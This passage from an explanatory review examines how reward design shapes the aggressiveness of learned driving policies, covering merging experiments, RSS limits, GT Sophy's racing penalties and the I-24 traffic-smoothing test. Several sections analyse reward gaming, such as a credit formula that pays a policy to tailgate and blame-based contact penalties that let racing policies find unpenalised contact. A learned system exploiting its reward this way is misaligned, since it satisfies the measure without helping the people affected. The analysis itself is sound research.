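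Even a perfect estimate of what drivers do would not settle what a car ought to do, because how much to delay a passenger for the sake of strangers is a value judgement. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that an autonomous car could become more competitive while merging, as people do. This would make it predictable, which is their main aim, but it would also copy the behaviour that courtesy terms are meant to restrain. Sun and colleagues warn that a cost function learned from people may not be right for a car, and suggest that designers could set λ above the human level, particularly when the car has no passengers.

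### Cars that learn to make room

For trained policies, the most direct comparison of selfish and altruistic rewards comes from a group of researchers who trained several cars at once. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a motorway with four learning cars among simulated human drivers, and another car trying to join from a ramp. The human drivers followed the IDM, with lane changes governed by the MOBIL rule. Each learning car's reward was

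reward = cos φ · own + sin φ · (sin θ · other learning cars + cos θ · human drivers)

The angle φ sets altruism in general, and θ divides it between the other learning cars and the human drivers. A car's own reward depended on distance, speed and smoothness. The social part counted other vehicles' speed and similar measures, and added a bonus when the joining car got in. When the joining car had a human driver, the results were:

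| Learning cars on the motorway | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | More than half | More than half |
| Altruistic only towards one another | More than half | More than half |
| One altruistic towards everyone | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| All altruistic towards everyone | 12.2% | 12.8% |

The second row shows that cars trained this way are altruistic only toward the drivers their reward counts. Cars whose reward counted one another's interests but not people's left the human driver on the ramp about as often as selfish cars did. In a companion paper, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) found that the same kind of car let another learning car in almost every time.

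Much of the large effect comes from the design of the task. No vehicle could stop on the ramp or the motorway, so a car that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end, which is why the two columns nearly match. Toghi and colleagues also arranged the traffic so that no single car could open a gap, and the merge bonus had roughly ten times the influence of the other reward terms. The experiment shows that cars rewarded for letting someone in will learn to do it together. It provides less evidence about whether a general concern for others would produce the same behaviour without the bonus.

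The learning cars here are mostly on the main road, so selfishness means refusing to make room for merging cars, whereas in the earlier experiments it meant taking small gaps. Refusing to make room is not in itself aggressive driving, though the difference may matter little to a merging driver who is running out of ramp.

The altruistic cars typically made room for a merging car by having one of them brake and hold back the traffic behind while the others sped up. In the companion paper, a strongly altruistic car stayed slow until the merging car was in, while a weakly altruistic one braked briefly and then accelerated past. Toghi and colleagues answer the objection that this disadvantages the drivers held up behind by showing that vehicles travelled further on average than when the learning cars were selfish. But crashes also shorten the distance travelled, and the selfish cars' episodes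 contained many more of them, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. A comparison limited to episodes in which the merge succeeded would show how much distance the drivers behind lost to the delay.

Toghi and colleagues trained cars at many values of φ and found that the combined rate of crashes and failed merges was lowest between the selfish and altruistic extremes. They had predicted that too much altruism would keep a car from learning basic driving skills. Poots's merging policy also did worse at 90° than at 45°.

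### Altruistic cars also learn from their traffic

Even when the reward includes other drivers' interests, the learned behavior still depends on the training traffic. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) varied the simulated humans from conservative drivers, who kept a time gap of 3 seconds, to aggressive ones, who kept half a second. The altruistic cars slowed down among aggressive drivers to hold the traffic back, but sped up among conservative drivers because those drivers would make room for the joining car anyway.

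That was efficient, but it meant that cars trained only among conservative drivers did badly in aggressive traffic. Valiente and colleagues believe the cars had learned to rely on other drivers to yield. Selfish policies develop the same dependence when simulated traffic yields to them, but these cars developed it even though their reward explicitly included other drivers' interests. Cars trained among moderate or mixed drivers did better when moved to different traffic.

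The benefit of altruism over selfishness also grew as the human drivers became more aggressive. In aggressive traffic, crashes occurred in 0.2 per cent of episodes when all four learning cars were altruistic and in 24.1 per cent when only one was. In conservative traffic, the figures were 0 and 2.3 per cent. A manufacturer that put a few altruistic cars on the road might therefore get little of the improvement a whole fleet would bring, at least in situations where several cars must act together, unlike an ordinary merge, where one car chooses between two gaps.

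### Guessing what other people want

All these designs need a number for how well another driver is doing, and each group of researchers chose it differently. Sun's design gives the car the other driver's cost function, Schwarting's infers a reward from recordings, and Toghi's mainly uses the other car's speed. A measure based on speed alone would not penalize merging 3 m ahead of another car at exactly that car's speed.

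The weight depends on this choice as well. If a designer halves the scale of the follower's losses, a policy set to 45° behaves like one set to about 27° on the original scale. An angle or a λ therefore can't be carried from one paper to another without checking its units.

A learner can also satisfy the measure without helping anyone. In Toghi and colleagues' papers, the credit for a human driver's welfare takes the form

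credit = that driver's speed / (η · distance^ψ)

where η and ψ are constants. Dividing by distance is meant to give nearby drivers more weight than distant ones. But the ego vehicle partly controls the distance. With ψ at 1, following a fast car at 10 m instead of 20 m doubles the credit for its speed, so the formula pays the policy to tailgate. Toghi and colleagues report nothing of the kind, perhaps because the merge bonus dominated the training, and a collision penalty would discourage the closest following. Fixing each driver's weight at the start of an encounter would remove the incentive.

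Rewards for keeping a distance have a related weakness, because a policy rewarded for the gap to the car behind can widen it by driving up close to the car in front. This may be why Poots's altruistic policy sometimes closed quickly on the vehicle ahead. A direct penalty for making any nearby driver brake would be harder to avoid in an unhelpful way.

### Taking advantage of a considerate car

Valiente and colleagues warn that human drivers could exploit over-cautious autonomous cars. They don't test this, but the game of chicken predicts the same thing.

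A courtesy term could reward the other driver for being pushy. In the merge from the opening section, the follower needs to brake at 2.7 m/s² to avoid contact. If the follower speeds up from 28 to 30 m/s on seeing the ego vehicle's indicator, the required braking rises to 10² / (2 × 12), or 4.2 m/s². If the courtesy term penalizes imposed braking, the ego vehicle now faces a larger penalty for merging and is more likely to wait, so the follower has gained priority by accelerating. Calculating the penalty from the follower's speed before the indicator came on would remove most of that advantage.

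Another defence is to estimate how considerate the other driver is. Li, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, gave both drivers a reward of the form

γ · (selfish part) + (1 − γ) · (courteous part)

The planner starts with several possible values of γ for the other driver and updates the probability of each as that driver moves. Suppose there are only two possible values, 1 and 0.5, and they start out equally likely. If the other driver then eases off in a way that is four times as likely under 0.5, the probability of 0.5 rises to 80 per cent. The estimate of γ, a probability-weighted average, falls from 0.75 to 0.6.

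How the car uses the estimate depends on its own γ. A considerate car can use it to avoid a standoff with a driver who won't yield, while a selfish car can use it to find drivers who will, as Lee and colleagues' left-turning car seemed to do.

The socially trained policy's win in Yang and colleagues' tournament suggests that being considerate doesn't always put a driver at a disadvantage. That might not last against people who meet the same car every day. They could presumably learn which cars always stop as quickly as Sagheb and colleagues' participants learned to resist a robot's influence.

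### Limits instead of weights

A fixed limit on what the car may impose avoids estimating anybody's preferences. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such limits, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One of its principles forbids reckless cutting in, which it makes precise with a minimum distance between a front and a rear car:

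safe distance = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

This distance covers a bad case in which the front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car, at speed v_r, accelerates at a during its response time ρ and only then brakes, at b_min or harder. If the ego vehicle moves into a lane with less than this distance to the car behind, it has created the danger and is responsible for it. Under nuPlan's at-fault rule, however, the ego vehicle would not be at fault if that car then hit it from behind.

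The formula contains nothing about what the rear driver wants, but someone has to choose its constants. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² during it, and hard braking at 8 m/s² by the front car, the two merges from the opening section come out as follows:

| Braking assumed for the rear car | Safe distance, joining at 20 m/s | Safe distance, joining at 27 m/s |
|---|---|---|
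| 4 m/s² | 94 m | 74 m |
| 8 m/s² | 42 m | 21 m |
| *Actual gap* | *12 m* | *30 m* |

The slow merge fails whether or not the rear driver can be relied on to brake hard. The assertive merge passes if the driver can be, and fails badly otherwise. The value judgement has therefore moved from the weight on other people's interests to the amount of braking that a car may expect of them, which engineers can at least measure and regulators can debate in public. MOBIL's braking limit works the same way. Valiente and colleagues made their simulated drivers aggressive or conservative partly by setting this limit at 12 or 2 m/s², respectively.

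A limit also gives the policy no reason to impose less braking than the limit allows. If a rule allows imposed braking of up to 3 m/s², a selfish policy closing at 8 m/s can merge into any gap longer than 10.7 m. It will take an 11 m gap even if a 40 m gap is a moment away, as long as the shorter one saves any time. A courtesy weight would penalise the 11 m gap more than the 40 m one, but a large enough time saving can outweigh that penalty. In the merge calculation, a policy that weights both drivers equally still cuts in once the ego vehicle stands to gain more than 10 seconds, whereas a limit applies however much time the car would save.

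Most of the systems in this section combine a safety constraint with a reward that includes other drivers' interests. Schwarting and colleagues require every plan to meet a safety constraint, then use the SVO angle to choose among the plans that remain. Li and colleagues' planner discards unsafe branches of its search before comparing rewards. Valiente and colleagues added a filter to their altruistic cars that simulates each proposed action a few steps ahead and rejects it if the time to collision with any nearby vehicle, including one behind, falls below a threshold. The filter does not require the safest available action, which they say could make the car too conservative. With the filter, their cars crashed in 0.2 per cent of episodes in aggressive traffic, against 3.1 per cent for the group's earlier altruistic cars without it. The newer cars also had a revised reward and learning algorithm,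 so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

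## Has the tendency appeared against human drivers or on public roads?

In nearly all the experiments so far, a formula, a recording or another copy of the policy controlled the other cars. A direct test of the tendency would put a car among human drivers after training it on a reward that ignores them, let it choose its own gaps, and record how hard the drivers behind it braked. Two projects partly meet these conditions. In one, a learned policy raced against some of the world's best players of a driving game, but it was rewarded for beating them. In the other, about 100 cars with automated speed control, some using learned controllers, drove in ordinary traffic near Nashville, but the controllers could not change lanes.

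### A racer that needed a reason to overtake

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), a policy that Sony AI trained to drive in a realistic PlayStation racing game. It adjusts its steering, acceleration and braking ten times a second. Its basic reward increased with distance covered along the track and decreased when the car left the track, hit a wall or lost grip.

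With that reward, GT Sophy learned to follow the car ahead if that car was fast enough, collecting the reward for progress without risking a crash. It did not attack its rivals. This fits the break-even formula, since overtaking a fast car gains almost nothing. The same policy would have had a reason to pass a slow car.

To make GT Sophy race, the team added a reward for gaining ground:

passing reward = sum over nearby opponents of (distance to opponent before the step − distance after it)

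The distance is positive for an opponent ahead and negative for one behind, and the term covers cars from 20 m behind to 40 m ahead. If GT Sophy is doing 60 m/s behind a car doing 58 m/s, it gains 0.2 m in a tenth of a second. If it can make that car slow to 50 m/s, it gains 1 m in the same time, so the reward from this term is five times as large. The passing reward therefore made the policy compete with other cars, which the basic reward had not done.

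### What happened when the contact penalties were wrong

Some contact between cars is normal in racing, and human judges called stewards decide which contact deserves a penalty. Their rules are ambiguous, and a decision can depend on how the contact affected the other driver's race. The game detected when two cars touched but not who was to blame, so the GT Sophy team had to write its own penalties.

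The researchers first tried to assign blame from the circumstances of each collision. As they tried to make these judgments more accurate, they got policies that stewards and test drivers considered much too aggressive. The paper does not explain why. One plausible reason is that if the reward penalizes only blameworthy contact, a policy trained by trial and error will find kinds of contact that it isn't penalized for. nuPlan's at-fault rule has a similar loophole for a car that cuts in and gets hit from behind.

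For the final races, the team penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the worst kinds:

| Penalty | When it applied | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | GT Sophy touched another car | Fixed |
| Rear-end | GT Sophy touched a car in front | Grew with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision (one track only) | GT Sophy hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a bend without having been hit from behind | Fixed |

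The rear-end term therefore gave a penalty 25 times as large for running into a car at a speed difference of 10 m/s as for doing so at 2 m/s.

The third penalty was for the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the Le Mans 24-hour race. Raising the penalty for all collisions there made the policy drive very cautiously. A separate penalty for unsporting contact discouraged collisions without making GT Sophy too cautious to race.

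The team also removed parts of the collision penalties, trained new policies, and ran each in ten seven-lap races against copies of the final version. The new policies were notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. This is good evidence that the penalties restrained the policy, partly because the people judging it know the sport. However, a penalty for contact does not cover everything that counts as aggressive on a road. For example, GT Sophy learned to block cars behind it, which is a legitimate racing tactic and was not penalized if the cars did not touch.

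### The opponents mattered as well

GT Sophy's behaviour also depended on its training opponents. A version trained only against the game's relatively slow built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Because the researchers varied the opponents and not the penalties, this supports the earlier finding that training traffic affects aggression separately from the reward.

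Training only against copies of itself did not prepare GT Sophy for people either. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. A policy that has only followed its own copies hasn't learned to allow for this, and it runs into the back of the human's car. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mix of its older versions and the built-in drivers. The self-play planners had similar trouble with recorded traffic, but Wurman's team had to prepare for real opponents.

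Four of the best Japanese players raced four GT Sophy cars in July 2021 and won by 86 points to 70. In the October rematch, GT Sophy won by 104 to 52. Between the two events, GT Sophy's developers enlarged the network, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and made what they call small modifications to some features and rewards. Because they changed all of these together, it is unclear how much the penalties contributed to the win.

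The October race at Sarthe had the most incidents. GT Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show which side drove more aggressively.

The start of that race was especially difficult because eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a tight series of bends. A group of GT Sophy cars could get through fairly smoothly, but with humans among them there was always a fair amount of bumping. For the first 2,100 m, the team used a policy whose starts test drivers had found acceptable, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, they used the starting policy for the whole race and the results were similar. The gentler policy may therefore have hurt the results little, though one race is weak evidence.

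People also selected the policies that raced. Training produced thousands of saved versions, and a committee chose among them for speed and good behaviour before test drivers tried the finalists. The champions therefore raced against better-behaved policies than the reward alone would reliably have produced.

### Two weights, from timid to aggressive

A later Sony AI study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), changed the reward weights more systematically in *Gran Turismo 7*, a newer version of the game. The researchers ranked recorded drives from aggressive to timid in 118 paired comparisons, then fitted the weights on overtaking and collisions so that the reward agreed with the ranking. They used both a standard fitting method, cross-entropy, and their own, Soft-TAC.

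| Intended style and method | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | Near 0 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 |

The team repeated the fitting with six random seeds and trained a new policy on each resulting reward. Each policy then drove 552 different cars at Sarthe, starting last behind 19 built-in opponents. Compared with the default, the aggressive Soft-TAC policies collided and left the track significantly more often. They did not attempt significantly more passes or finish significantly higher, probably because they lost whatever they gained when they spun or ran onto the grass. The timid Soft-TAC policies collided less, attempted fewer passes and finished lower.

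Repeating the training makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of single networks. It shows that changing two ordinary-looking weights can move a policy a long way in either direction. Comparing the two aggressive rewards nearly isolates the effect of the overtaking weight, since both had almost no collision penalty. Policies trained with the larger overtaking weight left the track significantly more often, but Muslimani and colleagues report a significant rise in collisions only relative to the default reward. Most of the extra collisions may therefore have come from nearly removing the collision penalty.

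The study somewhat exaggerates the difference between the styles because the team picked the policies from each training run that scored best on the intended style, for example those with the most collisions for the aggressive style. No human drivers took part, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have responded.

### From the track to the road

Evidence from racing applies only partly to traffic. The passing reward benefits a driver for another driver's loss, and few designers would include such a term in the reward for a road car. The amount of aggression in these experiments therefore does not indicate how much a reward that ignores other drivers would produce. Racing drivers also expect opponents to pressure them, and a crash in a game injures nobody.

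The difficulties with penalties are more likely to carry over to public roads. Road users also follow norms that nobody has written down precisely, and contact is much easier to detect in a simulator than rudeness. The early braking problem applies to any policy that has learned exactly when copies of itself slow down. It could be worse on an ordinary road, where drivers vary more than eight practised racers do.

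### A hundred cars near Nashville

The motorway test had the opposite aim, to make traffic smoother for everybody. Human drivers tend to overreact slightly to the car ahead, and these overreactions can grow from car to car into a wave that stops traffic for no visible reason. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a large American research group put 100 Nissans, Cadillacs and Toyotas on Interstate 24 in November 2022 to damp these waves. A central computer sent the cars target speeds, and a controller in each car adjusted its speed to the traffic ahead. Some of the available controllers used reinforcement learning, and others used conventional methods.

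*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team trained the learned controllers. In the simulator, a lead car replayed a speed recording from the same motorway. One learning car followed it in a single lane, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The simulated drivers used the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that made disturbances grow as they passed down the line. When the learning car braked sharply, the effect spread through the drivers behind it.

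*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro's summary of the Berkeley researchers' own account, reports that the policy lost reward for the energy used by human drivers behind it. The design also set thresholds for the gap to the car ahead. Because the reward took other drivers into account, the policy's good behaviour in the test cannot show that a reward that ignored them would have been safe.

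The cars' controllers received data on the car itself and the vehicle in front, but none on the vehicle behind, whose driver they were helping. The policy had to learn in simulation how to follow the vehicle in front in a way that saves fuel further back, then drive that way without data on the result. This can work for smoothing traffic waves, because the same gentle driving helps whoever is behind. It would not be enough for a merge, where the right choice depends on how fast the car behind is approaching.

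A controller can also save other drivers fuel without serving their interests. In one simulated traffic wave, the learned controller for low speeds reduced fuel use by about 18 per cent and average speed by less than 2 per cent. In free-flowing traffic, however, it cut average speed by 27.5 per cent, so drivers stuck behind it would have saved fuel but lost a good deal of time. Jang and colleagues avoided this by combining it with a second controller for higher speeds, which left speeds in free-flowing traffic almost unchanged.

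### When people take the gap

A car smooths traffic by leaving a gap ahead, so that it can ease off the accelerator while others brake. INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, noted in an article on the test that large gaps could anger other drivers or let them cut in.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model of cut-ins fitted to data from Interstate 24. At each step, the chance that another vehicle cuts in depends on the speed of the car ahead and the size of the gap to it. The team used the model only to evaluate controllers, so no vehicle cut in during the policy's training.

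Suppose the car is leaving a gap of 60 m at 25 m/s, or 2.4 seconds, and a vehicle 5 m long cuts into the middle. The car's gap is now 27.5 m, or 1.1 seconds. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the new vehicle to restore the 60 m gap, it needs about 16 seconds, and everyone behind has to slow with it. If another driver then takes the new gap, the process starts again. A smoothing policy thus faces a milder form of the problem that a car that readily yields has with pushy drivers.

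According to brainai-pro's summary, energy savings around the controlled cars in the road test were 15 to 20 per cent. Since the fleet used several kinds of controller and a central planner, the figure does not measure what the learned policies achieved by themselves. The test is also weak evidence about aggressive driving, because the controllers managed only speed and so could not cut in on anyone. They could have followed too closely, but the gap thresholds discouraged that. The test does show that a policy trained on a reward that includes other drivers can run in real traffic.

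### Robotaxis and selectable driving styles

Neither project shows whether the tendency has appeared in the robotaxis and driver-assistance systems that companies have put on public roads. That question remains open, and reports of pushy driving alone could not answer it.

A commercial car might take smaller gaps because its engineers lowered the safety margin in a hand-written planner after the car kept getting stuck. It might also have learned from recordings of assertive human drivers, or been trained on a reward that ignored the driver behind. All three causes could produce the same merge, so a passenger or journalist couldn't tell from the merge which one was responsible.

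An aggressive mode that the owner can select is even weaker evidence, because somebody intended the car to drive that way, and the tendency at issue is one that designers did not ask for. Such a mode could still involve a learned reward. A company could use reward conditioning to offer customers the kind of switch that Wei and colleagues made with their hesitant policy, and the car's behavior would then come from both a learned reward and a deliberate decision.

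To attribute a car's behaviour to its reward, an investigator would need to know what the reward contained and which part of the system chose the manoeuvre. The most useful test would compare two software versions that differ only in whether training penalised making other vehicles brake, and would measure how human drivers behind each car responded.
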